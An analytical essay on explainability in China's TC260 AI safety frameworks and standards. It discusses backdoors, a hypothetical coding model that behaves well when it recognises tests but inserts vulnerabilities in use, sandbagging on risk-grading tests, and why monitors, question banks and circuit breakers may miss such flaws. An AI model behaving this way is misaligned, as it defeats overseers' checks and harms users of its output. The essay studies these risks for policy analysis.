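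Under the next guideline, 6.2(e), which covers only responsibility, service providers should review developers' responsibility statements so that responsibility can be traced back to any other AI model the product uses. For users in sectors such as government and health, TC260 recommends regular audits of a system's application scenarios, safety, reliability and controllability, but does not list explainability.

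Asia Growth Partners reads these duties in much the same way in the advice for multinational companies that it presents alongside TC260's text. It tells companies to ask whether they can explain important outputs in plain terms, and whether their teams can quickly work out why a system produced a result. It mentions fewer complaints as one benefit. It also suggests stronger testing and explainability for high-risk projects before senior staff approve them. This is a little closer to safety verification, though the advice doesn't mention examining a network. This is one adviser's reading, but companies often learn from such advisers what a voluntary document means for them.

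### The closing table

TC260's closing table lists 26 risks, with one or more technical measures for each. The rows below matter most for explainability. Two of them mention backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses or behaviours that an attacker plants and can later trigger.

| Risk | Technical measure | What the measure asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explainability, 3.1.1(a) | 4.1.1(a) | Better explainability and predictability |
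| Bias and discrimination, 3.1.1(b) | 4.1.1(b) | Secure development standards |
| Stealing and tampering, including planted backdoors, 3.1.1(d) | 4.1.1(b) | Secure development standards |
| Unreliable output, such as invented facts, 3.1.1(e) | 4.1.1(a) and (b) | Better explainability, and secure development standards |
| Exploitation of defects and backdoors, 3.1.3(a) | 4.1.3(a) and (b) | Disclosure and labels, and protection for platforms that host many models |
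| Errors in fields such as driving and medical diagnosis, 3.2.2(a) | 4.2.2(b) | Tracing the end use of AI, to prevent uses such as making weapons |
| AI becoming uncontrollable, 3.2.4(c) | 4.2.4(b) | Emergency controls in key sectors |

The framework lists the explainability measure for only two of the 26 risks, poor explainability and unreliable output. Including it for unreliable output makes sense, because someone who can see how a model arrived at an invented fact has a better chance of correcting it. For uncontrollable AI, TC260 describes systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The only technical measure it lists for this risk is that AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency management and control. These sectors include government, critical information infrastructure (such as power and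 communications networks) and areas that directly affect public safety or health.

The framework seems to treat opacity mainly as a problem of outputs that people can't understand or rely on, and loss of control as an emergency to be contained. The table includes nothing about examining a model beforehand for signs that it might resist control.

The table doesn't list explainability as a measure against uncontrollable AI, but this is weak evidence that TC260 thinks it irrelevant to keeping AI under control. Every risk in the table takes its measures from the group with the matching number, so model risks in 3.1.1 take theirs from 4.1.1, and ethical risks in 3.2.4 take theirs from 4.2.4. Clause 4.2.4 contains only two measures, one on data filtering and output checks against discrimination and the other on emergency controls. Once TC260 had put uncontrollable AI among the ethical risks, explainability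 could not appear beside it. Testing and alignment are missing for the same reason, and their absence doesn't suggest that the committee thinks them irrelevant to control.

Some of the pairings are also careless. The table pairs wrong medical diagnoses with a measure on tracing the end use of AI, whose examples are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The row for bias omits explainability, although an explanation is one of the main ways a refused applicant can discover discrimination. So if a missing entry were proof, the table would also be evidence against part of the accountability reading.

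The table does show TC260's priorities. TC260 treated loss of control as a future ethical risk of applications, and none of its measures for that group of risks are about understanding models. Sheehan and Singer point out that loss of control receives more attention in Framework 2.0.

Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, deliberately makes a similar separation. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance") proposes separate benchmarks for transparency and prevention. Transparency, including that of the algorithmic black box, is a response to the difficulty of 事后追责 (pursuing responsibility after the event) and to a broader problem of understanding. Keeping AI under control belongs to prevention, which relies on safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. The abstract shows that a Chinese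 writer on AI safety can take opacity seriously without relying on transparency for prevention, but it doesn't discuss the Framework, so it isn't evidence of what TC260's drafters intended.

### The case for a safety purpose

There is a reasonable case that the Framework comes closer to safety verification than the table suggests. It rests mostly on 4.1.1(a) and 5.6.

The first of these clauses covers internal structure and calls for an explanation that matches the real process. TC260 could have limited it to output results if it had wanted only reasons for decisions. The inclusion of predictability also suggests a broader aim. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to forecast its decisions, but such a forecast is of little use to a loan applicant who is contesting a decision and needs to know what happened.

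Clause 5.6 is stronger evidence because it gives preventing harm as the purpose of explainability. "Unintended decisions" could include ordinary errors, such as a self-driving car misreading a road sign, but "malicious consequences" is an odd phrase for that kind of error, and the clause would also fit a system that pursues something its developers never intended. In the closing table, TC260 lists explainability research in a separate column of governance measures, apparently beside all six risks of models and algorithms. Those six include tampering and adversarial attack, where examining a model's internals might reveal something that tests had missed.

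On this reading, the developers' guidelines may leave explanation out partly because methods for examining large networks were immature in 2024, as they still are. A committee that cared about these methods would sensibly ask for research and leave companies to do what they already could. But this doesn't fully explain the omission, because TC260 asked developers to produce "effective and reliable" alignment methods even though nobody had a reliable one. It could also have asked them to examine a model's internals as far as current methods allow.

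On balance, these clauses show that TC260 wants explainability partly for safety, not only for accountability. But they don't turn that aim into a check, because neither clause specifies who would carry it out, when, or what decision would depend on the result. A research institute could follow 5.6 fully without any developer having to delay a release.

### A hospital system gives a wrong diagnosis

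TC260's Framework gives "smart diagnosis and treatment" as an example of a use in which wrong decisions threaten people's safety. A hospital's AI system might, for instance, report a healthy lung on a chest scan. If the doctor accepts the result, the patient's cancer could go untreated for months.

Several of the guidelines should have helped before the error. The provider should have told the hospital how accurate the system was and planned how to explain important decisions. The hospital, as a user in a key area, should have avoided relying completely on AI. It should also have recorded and analysed the cases in which doctors rejected the system's advice. If doctors had often overruled it on one type of scan, those records might have revealed the weakness without anyone examining the network's internal workings.

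After the error, the hospital needs to know what went wrong. The software may have attached another patient's scan to the file, which logs would show without any explanation of the model. Or the system may have relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark that one scanner prints in the corner of its images. Engineers could cover the mark, run the scan again and see whether the diagnosis changed. Such tests can explain the output. A strict reading of 4.1.1(a) would have the engineers study the network itself, but they would need to do so only if the tests failed.

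If the provider had built its product on another company's model, the responsibility statements that TC260 recommends should show which company is responsible for which part. The provider should also report the incident to the authorities. The developer should be able to restore an earlier version, and the hospital should be able to switch quickly to human readings in the meantime.

The patient's position is weaker because the guidelines describe what the provider owes to users, and here the user is the hospital. She could try invoking Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, since the law's definition of automated decision-making includes assessments of health, but the hospital might reply that a doctor made the decision. She could also use the public complaints channel that the Framework proposes, if the authorities have set one up.

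Apart from that gap, the clauses fit the case well. They cover warning, correction, tracing and responsibility, and most of this work requires records and tests more than an understanding of the network's internals.

### A model passes its tests and behaves differently in use

Suppose a company trains a model to write software for other businesses. The model writes sound code in tests, but in use it occasionally inserts a weakness that would let an intruder in.

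The developer has followed the guidelines, testing regularly with varied datasets and in a sandbox, and writing detailed reports. It also trained the model with an alignment method, and its evidence that this worked was the model's good behaviour in the same tests. What happens next depends on the cause, and the Framework covers some causes better than others.

Real use may differ from the tests in some ordinary way, such as when customers have older software. TC260 treats this as a robustness risk, since AI systems are vulnerable to "complex and changing operational environments". The guidelines call for wider testing, which is a sensible response.

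Another possibility is that an attacker planted a backdoor, so that the model inserts the weakness only when a certain phrase appears. The Framework mentions backdoors twice, but its technical measures against them are secure development, disclosure and platform protection. Secure development may keep the attacker out. If it fails, testers would have to guess the phrase, which could be almost anything. Examining the model's internals might reveal the backdoor without the phrase, though no method can guarantee this.

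The hardest case is a model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them, even though nobody planted that behaviour. More test scenarios may not help, because the model could recognise those too. The Framework's risk list has no entry for this, and the nearest one, uncontrollable AI, describes much more dramatic behaviour. TC260 could not have drawn on the examples of test recognition from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, because they concern models released after the Framework.

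For the second and third causes, most of the remaining protection comes after release. Service providers should monitor risks in real time, guard against unexpected results and behavioural errors, and report incidents. The developer can then withdraw the model or restore an earlier version. These measures depend on someone noticing the problem, and monitoring might not detect a rare flaw in otherwise good code until an intruder used it.

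Emergency controls have the same limitation, and clause 4.2.4(b) requires them only for AI systems in key sectors. A bank or power company might have such controls for its own AI systems, but a small retailer that bought the same model would have to rely on the general emergency-response mechanism that TC260 proposes for AI incidents.

Clause 4.1.1(a) is the only technical measure that could lead a developer to look inside the model before release. A safety team could cite it to justify comparing the model's activations in tests with those in ordinary use, as Anthropic has done. But the guidelines for developers do not recommend this comparison, and the Framework has no rule on whether a company could still release the model if the comparison revealed something worrying.

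## What the 2025 version of the Framework changed

TC260 and the emergency response centre CNCERT released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, again during China's cybersecurity week. It discusses loss of control at greater length and proposes more specific emergency measures. Explainability is still one of the technical measures. But commentators describe the responses to loss of control as human authority, shutdown and safety assessment, and a company could adopt all three without understanding how its model works.

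This reading depends partly on what commentators chose to report. Sheehan and Singer discuss the new material on loss of control in some detail but mention neither explainability nor research on model internals. They were writing about China's priorities as a whole, so they could have passed over a minor clause, but they would have been less likely to miss a requirement that developers examine a model before release.

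Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, attributes the drafting to "the Chinese government", working with research organisations and companies. In the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC's own notice more modestly calls Framework 2.0 a technical document of the standards committee and credits CNCERT with organising the work. It lists the main tasks as tracking how risks evolve, refining the risk categories, exploring ways to grade risks and updating the countermeasures. The notice does not mention explainability.

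Two technical developments helped prompt the revision, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025). In the article's account, the release of small, capable open-source models made AI easier to deploy, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made it much more capable. The article does not present these written steps as a way to understand the models. The steps can leave out something important even though they look like an explanation, as Anthropic's expense audit showed.

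### Opacity and loss of control are still apart

TC260 kept the overall structure of Framework 1.0, with its principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. The biggest structural change is a third class of risk, as SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The new class, "derivative" risks, covers the wider effects of large-scale AI use, such as job losses, energy demand and threats to education.

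The 2024 text of Framework 1.0 has only two classes of risk, inherent and application. Some summaries, including one in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, mistakenly say it also has a third class, derivative risks. The three-part list that Geopolitechs gives for 1.0 probably describes the arrangement in 2.0. That list puts poor explainability among the inherent risks, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control among the derivative risks, along with students' loss of creativity and the electricity that data centres use.

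If that is right, TC260 moved uncontrollable AI out of the application risks and left opacity where it was. The committee may still see a connection between the two, and the closing table in 1.0 didn't rule one out either. A committee that sorts risks by where they arise will list a property of models separately from a danger to society, even if it believes that the property contributes to the danger.

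The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most for explainability.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Poor explainability | An inherent risk | Apparently still an inherent risk |
| AI beyond human control | An ethical risk of applications | Apparently a derivative risk, with fuller discussion |
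| Technical response to loss of control | Emergency management in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control in extreme situations |
| Human authority | A guideline for users in key areas | The first item in an appendix of principles |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk |
| Safety guidelines | For four groups, including developers and providers | For each stage of the life cycle |

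Geopolitechs lists four of the technical measures in Framework 2.0: explainability, adversarial training, watermarking and kill switches. Adversarial training exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Watermarking puts a hidden mark in a model's output. The list shows that TC260 still wants explainability and also wants a way to stop a system, but not that either is meant to support the other. A company can install a kill switch on a model that nobody understands, and arguably has more reason to do so than if the model were well understood.

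### The principle of human control

Framework 2.0 adds a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, and an appendix called "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". The appendix begins with loss of control. TC260 calls for a "human control system" at "critical stages of AI systems", so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". China Daily describes the appendix as requiring ultimate human control and value alignment, but the Framework is not binding.

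This gives human authority a more prominent place than it had in 2024, when TC260 put it in a guideline for users in key areas. How well people can exercise that authority may depend on how much the system explains. For example, a doctor has final authority over a diagnosis, but if the AI system reports only "healthy", she can only accept the report or read the scan herself. If the system also showed which part of the image led to its result, she might notice that it had relied on a mark from the scanner.

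An explanation for the doctor would not fit neatly under either the accountability sense or the safety-verification sense. Like the loan applicant's, it would concern a single output. But the doctor would receive it before anyone acted on the output, and would use it to decide whether to approve the diagnosis, not yet to correct a mistake or assign blame. So there is a good reason to want explainability for the sake of control that doesn't require examining the whole model.

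Explanations of this kind also would not help much with a hidden tendency. In the earlier example, a model occasionally inserts a weakness into otherwise sound code. Even a programmer with final authority over every line will approve the weakness if it is subtle and the model's stated reasons are plausible.

"Critical stages" could mean steps in a task, such as the moment before a payment goes out, or, more broadly, stages in a system's life, including its release. On the broader reading, someone must decide whether to release the model, and that person could reasonably ask for evidence from the model's internals. The principle would support that request, but it would equally support a manager who looked only at test scores, because it covers who decides and not what they should know.

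### Circuit breakers need a signal

As a countermeasure to loss of control, TC260 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in "extreme situations". An electrical circuit breaker trips by itself when the current exceeds a limit, so an AI version would presumably stop a system automatically when some measurement crossed a threshold, for instance if an agent began opening far more network connections than its task required. One-click control, judging by its name, would leave the decision to stop the system to a person.

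Neither the breaker nor the button requires an understanding of the model, but both depend on a sign that something is wrong, as the emergency controls in 1.0 do. If that sign has to come from the model's outputs, a subtle flaw may never trip the breaker or prompt anyone to press the button. A developer could instead connect the breaker to the model's activations and stop the system when a pattern associated with deception, for example, appeared, which would be safety verification during use. The phrase "mechanisms such as" allows for this, but TC260 gives only examples of ways to stop a system, with none of how to detect that it needs stopping.

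A week after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes them as a foundation for emergency response. These guidelines, too, apply once someone has noticed an incident.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, finds no existing definition of "loss of control" (失控) for AI in the Chinese literature, so it starts from the ordinary meaning of control. To control something, people must be able to assess it clearly and accurately and to correct its course. Control can then fail because the system stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or because people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

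Circuit breakers mainly address the second failure. The coding model would be an example of the first, since its owner could switch it off at any moment but doesn't know there is a reason to. The glossary also makes assessment part of control, which implies that people don't fully control a model they can't assess, even if they can reliably switch it off. This links understanding to control more clearly than anything commentators report from Framework 2.0. But it comes from an academic glossary, and a "clear and accurate" assessment could still rely on behavioural tests if they were good enough.

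In Framework 2.0, TC260 also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about missiles and about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Terrorists could obtain such knowledge through a system that does exactly what they ask. TC260 proposes excluding sensitive material in these fields from the training data. A developer might still want to question the model or examine its internals to check whether it had learned it by combining information from permitted sources. Counting how often "loss of control" appears in the document would therefore mix this risk with that of AI acting outside human direction.

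### Open models are harder to switch off

According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 is the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of models with open weights. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run the model. TC260 warns that defects in such a model can spread to products that other companies build on it, and that open weights will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". To address the spread of defects, TC260 proposes stronger assessment of how they pass from one model to another, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

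Open weights affect the choice between shutdown and verification more than the countermeasure suggests. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall downloaded copies, and a circuit breaker in the original service doesn't affect them. Shutdown therefore offers the least protection for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies release, so checking these models before release is more important.

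Open weights also let more people carry out that check, since a university or a customer can study a downloaded model's activations directly, whereas most users of a closed service see only its outputs. TC260 could have asked developers or outside researchers to examine widely used base models for hidden behaviour. The term "assessment" is broad enough to include such work, but testing only the finished products would also follow the recommendation.

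### Five levels of risk

In Framework 1.0, TC260 introduced the idea of grading AI systems. The 2025 version grades their risks as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it.

Opacity is not one of the three factors. Suppose that two banks of the same size score loan applications, one with a short list of rules that any employee can read and the other with a neural network. If assessors judged the two systems equally intelligent, both would receive the same grade, because their use and scale are identical, even though only the first bank could fully explain a refusal. In practice, the "intelligence" factor may capture some of the difference, because the most capable systems are usually neural networks. But that would be incidental, and a simple network can be opaque too.

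Assessors are likely to measure the intelligence factor with tests, and a model that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed would receive too low a grade.

Grading could still make a decision depend on the result of an explainability examination, which the explainability clauses in 1.0 did not do. TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt the grades to their own fields. A health or energy regulator could, for example, require an examination of a system's internals before allowing a system in the top two grades to operate. Such a requirement would be compatible with the three factors, though nothing in them suggests it.

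### Guidelines by stage

Framework 1.0 addressed its safety guidelines to groups such as developers and service providers. The 2025 version arranges them by stage of a system's life cycle, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. SESEC expects this to leave fewer gaps because the guidelines now match how companies build and run AI products. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures and compares the change to replacing a "declaration" with an "instruction manual".

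This arrangement improves on 1.0 by specifying when explainability work should happen. Developers could always postpone the open-ended improvement that TC260 asked for in 1.0, but a measure that belongs to the research and development stage should be complete before deployment. However, naming a stage identifies the responsible party less clearly than naming "developers" did. Several companies may take part in deployment, and each could assume that another has done the checking.

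The measures that Geopolitechs picks out are mostly about records and recovery:

- During research and development, companies should be able to return to an earlier version.
- During deployment, they should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities.
- During operation, they should keep logs and watermark output.
- Users should get advice about entering sensitive data and about relying on AI too much.

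These would help after the hospital's wrong diagnosis, when logs could show whether the software had opened the right patient's scan. They would help less with the coding model until somebody discovered the flaw. Five or six examples are too few to establish what the rest of a list of more than 30 contains, but they fit the 2024 guidelines' repeated emphasis on traceability and correction.

The governance measures may offer a better opening for safety verification. In them, TC260 calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". An outside assessor who examined models before release would fit the safety-verification sense well on three of the four questions: who receives the information, when, and for what decision. Whether the assessor would look at the models' internals is uncertain. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI safety as immature everywhere, and think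 China is behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. An assessment system built on today's methods would consist largely of behavioural tests.

### How Chinese experts read the revision

Chinese commentators have mostly written about control and extreme risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, argues in a Chinese-language expert explainer that the discussion of extreme risks is among the new version's most important updates because it brings existential risks into policy. His examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. China Daily also quotes him as saying that Framework 2.0 brings China closer to international norms and responds to shared concepts such as "trustworthy AI and AI for good".

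Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He says the core objective has shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. His commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so the regulator was at least comfortable with this interpretation. The remarks by both men that China Daily reports are about what China should prevent, and do not present better understanding of models as a way to prevent it.

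Wang's list also shows that "control" can cover stakes as different as social stability and human survival, so a censor and a safety researcher could both endorse the sentence. Sheehan and Singer make a similar point more bluntly, writing that the Communist Party fears AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control.

The paper by Weng Chunlu, the doctoral student at the Central Party School, predates Framework 2.0, since the journal received it in April 2025 and the revised version in May. It is still relevant because Weng is as worried about disaster as Hong and Wang but wants transparency largely for accountability. Weng starts from an extreme case, an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster, and argues that existing research pays too little attention to who creates a risk and to its effects on the future. The paper still treats transparency, which would cover algorithms,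 human-machine interactions and data flows, as separate from prevention.

It is hard to know how much these views matter. In Geopolitechs' view, academic debates on AI governance have had limited influence on policy, and the CAC uses the annual updates of the Framework to stay influential while it holds back from new binding rules. Experts also disagree about urgency. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The main concern behind China's binding AI rules so far has been political content, not loss of control.

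Sheehan and Singer conclude that the new passages on human control are mainly for a domestic audience, even though TC260 published an official English translation, as it had in 2024, and links the project to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They point out that the first version led to Chinese standards, and that the second came out at a domestic cybersecurity event although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. If they are right, the wording on human control and the lack of any clear demand to look inside models are both more likely to affect what Chinese companies have to do.

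### Version 3.0

Framework 2.0 is no longer the latest version. On 23 September 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a brief on TC260's Framework 3.0, "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". Its *AI Safety in China* also lists a brief from 10 September on the Chinese AI regulator's warnings about loss of control and about the combination of AI and biology. Official concern about loss of control therefore continued after the 2025 revision, and "the Framework" is now ambiguous on this subject without a version number.

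## How the Framework's wording becomes standards and tests

The Framework is voluntary and sets no level of explainability that a system must reach. A standard could set one, because standards normally specify what to measure, how to measure it and which result counts as a pass. Chinese standards now specify these in some detail for the content of a model's answers. They specify very little for explainability, although draft guidelines from January 2026 would have companies test explainability before they deploy certain systems.

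### A map of planned standards

Between 26 January and 21 February 2025, TC260 invited comments on a draft AI Safety Standards System, its plan for standards to support Framework 1.0. The plan matches standards to the Framework's types of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). By then TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three sets of implementation guidelines. It was working on one mandatory standard, six recommended ones and another set of guidelines.

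MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists the plan's groups as foundational standards, security management, key technologies, testing and evaluation, and products and applications. Neither SESEC nor MLex mentions a standard on explainability. If TC260 did plan one, it would correspond to the Framework's model and algorithm risks, which include poor explainability. Its group would matter more than its risk category, because a foundational standard might only define explainability, while a testing standard could give companies a way to measure it and a pass mark.

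No dedicated standard seems to have followed quickly. TC260's draft guidelines of January 2026 treat explainability as something to test, but none of the 11 standards and guides they formally rely on has explainability in its title. The International Organization for Standardization had already published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* in September 2025. It describes methods for explaining the behaviour, outputs and results of AI systems. The draft's bibliography includes four other international standards on AI but not this one, perhaps only because it was so new.

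### The safety standard for generative AI

The most detailed Chinese standard for chatbots is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's English translation is titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard is recommended and mainly covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It supports the filing and testing of those services, so providers that want their filings accepted have a strong reason to follow it.

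The standard has no explainability requirement. The nearest clause, 6.2, covers service transparency. Providers must publish the service's purpose and whom it suits, and must tell users about its limitations and the personal information it collects. They must also give "summary information on the models, algorithms, and other components" that the service uses. The standard doesn't specify how much a summary should contain, so a short description of the type of model would probably be enough. Providers should also disclose which foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath the product) they use, but assessors treat this as optional.

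The standard also does not require explanations in the accountability sense. A provider must offer a way to complain and set a time limit for dealing with complaints, but it does not have to explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer. The standard places much more emphasis on traceability. A company that collects its own training data must keep records of the collection, and an assessor samples at least 1,000 items to check that the records exist.

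The standard's history may partly explain the omission. TC260 based the standard on a technical document from February 2024, seven months before Framework 1.0, so the drafters did not start from the Framework's clause on explainability. However, the final text came out seven months after the Framework and is much more detailed than an earlier draft, according to CSET's introduction. TC260 had time to address explainability but instead added detail on other subjects, such as personal information and copyright in training data.

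### Question banks and pass rates

The standard measures safety mostly by the content of a model's answers. Appendix A lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful content in services with stricter safety requirements, such as medical information. No item covers a model that deceives its testers or resists human control.

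The table lists the main tests. The 90% pass mark for answers is in the body of the standard, while the other figures come from Appendix B, which contains assessment methods for reference.

| What the assessor tests | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions with people judging the answers, and 1,000 with software judging them | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both samples |
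| Refusing what it should refuse | 500 questions covering 17 risks | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Answering what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items checked by hand, and 10% of all data checked by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The bank for safe answers needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks involving core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so whoever builds the bank can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. They should update it at least once a month. The bank of questions that the model should answer covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, presumably so that a company can't pass with a model that refuses every sensitive question.

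These figures are lower than the 4,000 questions and 95% pass rate that the researchers at Tsinghua and Alibaba reported for filings in 2024.

A sample of 1,000 questions detects common faults well enough to reliably tell a model somewhat below the pass mark from one comfortably above it. If a model gives unacceptable answers to 12% of the questions in the bank, the assessor would expect about 120 failures in the sample, and the model would have roughly a 3% chance of passing with 100 or fewer.

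The test is much weaker against rare faults. If a model gives a faulty answer once in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no example. Even if one turned up, the model would still score 99.9%. The coding model that occasionally inserts a weakness into its software would pass easily, and insecure code isn't clearly among the 31 risks. A larger sample would help catch faults that occur at random, but not faults that disappear when the model detects a test. Questions from a bank about subversion and discrimination may be fairly easy to identify as test questions.

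### Backdoors, the nearest item to model internals

Clause 5.1(c) is the part of the standard most likely to lead a company to look inside its model. It requires the provider to regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal with any it finds, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or machine unlearning (trying to remove something the model has learned).

The clause doesn't say how to inspect the model. One method is to compare the model's activations on ordinary text with those on suspicious text, which would be safety verification. Another, purely behavioural method is to feed the model common backdoor triggers and watch how it responds. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, describes this second method in *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report", 2024). It can find only triggers that the testers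 think to try.

Appendix B leaves the choice of method open. The assessor checks that the company has a technical plan for detecting and handling backdoors and has kept records of doing so. The appendix sets no detection rate and doesn't require the assessor to repeat the search. A company could therefore meet this requirement with a thorough study of activations or a short list of trigger phrases, as long as it documented the work.

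### The evidence for one chatbot

Suppose a company wants to offer the public a text chatbot in Chinese and English, using a model it trained itself. The table lists the main evidence that an assessor following Appendix B would want to see. It is a reasonable guide to what the company must prepare, although the regulator's filing materials may differ. The company would have to file its algorithm separately under the 2022 rules.

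| Evidence | What it shows | Does it concern model internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of data sources, licences and user consent | Where the training data came from | No |
| Results of sampling the training data | How much of the data is illegal or harmful | No |
| Rules and training records for annotators | Whether the people labelling data knew what to do | No |
| Training records with safety measures and test results | How the company tried to make answers safer | No, they describe the training process and the model's outputs |
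| Results from the three question banks | How the model answers and refuses | No |
| Security audits of code and development tools | Whether the surrounding software has known flaws | No |
| Plan and records for detecting backdoors | Whether the company looked for planted behaviour | Possibly, depending on the method |
| Monitoring logs and emergency measures | Whether the company notices attacks and problems in use | No |
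| Fresh assessments after important updates | Whether the company tested the new version | No |
| Notices to users, and records of complaints | What users know and how they can object | No, beyond a summary of the model |

Only one of the ten items might involve the model's internals, and the company decides whether it does. A company that found a worrying pattern in its model's activations would have no obvious place to report it, except perhaps in the backdoor records.

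The evidence is still useful. Records of data sources can help engineers learn why a chatbot repeats a false claim, and a bank of 2,000 questions can reveal faults that a company would otherwise miss. CAICT reports that 252 generative AI products had completed filing by November 2024. Regulators can compare that many services much more easily with common tests than with a separate research project on each model.

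CSET thinks it is unclear how enforceable the standard's more demanding measures are, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

### Explainability as a test item

TC260's draft guidelines of January 2026, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* ("AI Application Safety Guidelines: General Principles"), go further. They apply to organisations that use AI in any industry, and the drafters included two large state banks, a health ministry data centre and companies such as Huawei and Ant Group. The text is a draft practice guide, so it is not binding, and TC260 could still change it.

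The draft addresses explainability at three points in a system's life. During design, developers should improve the system's explainability, along with fairness, robustness and several other properties (clause 6.2(a)). Before deployment, they should verify the system against chosen indicators, including explainability (可解释性等指标, clause 6.3(a)). If the system is involved in "major decisions" (重大决策), they should also test its explainability and transparency, check whether its decisions hold up when the input is disturbed, and search for risks such as backdoor attacks (clause 6.3(b)).

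Under the next clause, if a system falls slightly short of the planned level of safety, the developer should adjust the model and test again until it passes. If it falls far short, the developer should return to the design stage. Companies should repeat the tests every year, and after a serious incident or a significant change in how they use the system.

This is quite a change from Framework 1.0, whose clauses on explainability did not specify who would check it, when, or what would depend on the result. Under the draft, the organisation that builds and deploys the system checks its explainability before deployment, and can deploy it only if it passes. This fits the safety-verification sense.

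However, the draft doesn't make clear what the company has to explain. The specific test covers systems that make major decisions, which suggests that the company would have to explain individual decisions, such as a refused loan. An appendix describes this whole stage as checking a system "through testing and trial use and other means" (通过测试和试用等方式). A company could examine a model's internals as one of the "other means", but it could also run the system on sample cases and ask whether staff understood the reasons it gave.

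In clause 6.5(e), TC260 responds differently to the accountability problem that opacity creates, proposing a remedy that doesn't depend on explaining why an AI system failed. It notes that AI is unexplainable and prone to hallucination (inventing false information), and that liability for AI safety problems is hard to assign. It then encourages organisations to prepare unconditional relief for victims of major accidents in uses that affect people's physical safety. Victims would receive humanitarian help immediately, without having to give a reason (无理由).

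### Explainability and the risk grade

The draft also uses the five risk levels from Framework 2.0, and refers readers to national standards on classification and grading for the method of assigning them. An organisation first uses Framework 2.0 to identify the risks of its planned system, then bases the grade on those risks, the system's setting and its level of intelligence.

Under this order, opacity could affect the grade even though Framework 2.0 does not use it as a grading factor. An organisation that follows the Framework's list of risks would apparently have to consider poor explainability among the inherent ones. If two banks had similar loan systems, the one using an unexplainable network could receive a higher grade. The draft doesn't require this result, and an organisation could record the risk without changing the grade.

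Every organisation that builds or runs a system should have a safety "maturity level" at least as high as the system's grade. One that falls short should improve or be replaced by a more capable organisation. An organisation could therefore save money by grading its system low, and opacity is easier to understate than, for example, the number of users.

### What a company would measure

Companies need to know what counts as a good result to test explainability properly. The draft's glossary defines 14 terms, including "adversarial attack" and "data poisoning", but not explainability. For other terms it relies on two national vocabularies, including the AI terminology standard GB/T 41867, *Information technology* (2022). Even a definition would not tell companies how to measure explainability.

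For the indicators in clause 6.3(a), the draft refers to a single clause of GB/T 42888-2023, *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), which took effect in March 2024. That clause concerns building a test dataset, which provides cases for testing the system. Someone must still decide what to record in each case and how good the results must be. The draft has no equivalent of the 90% pass mark for safe answers, so a company would apparently choose its own.

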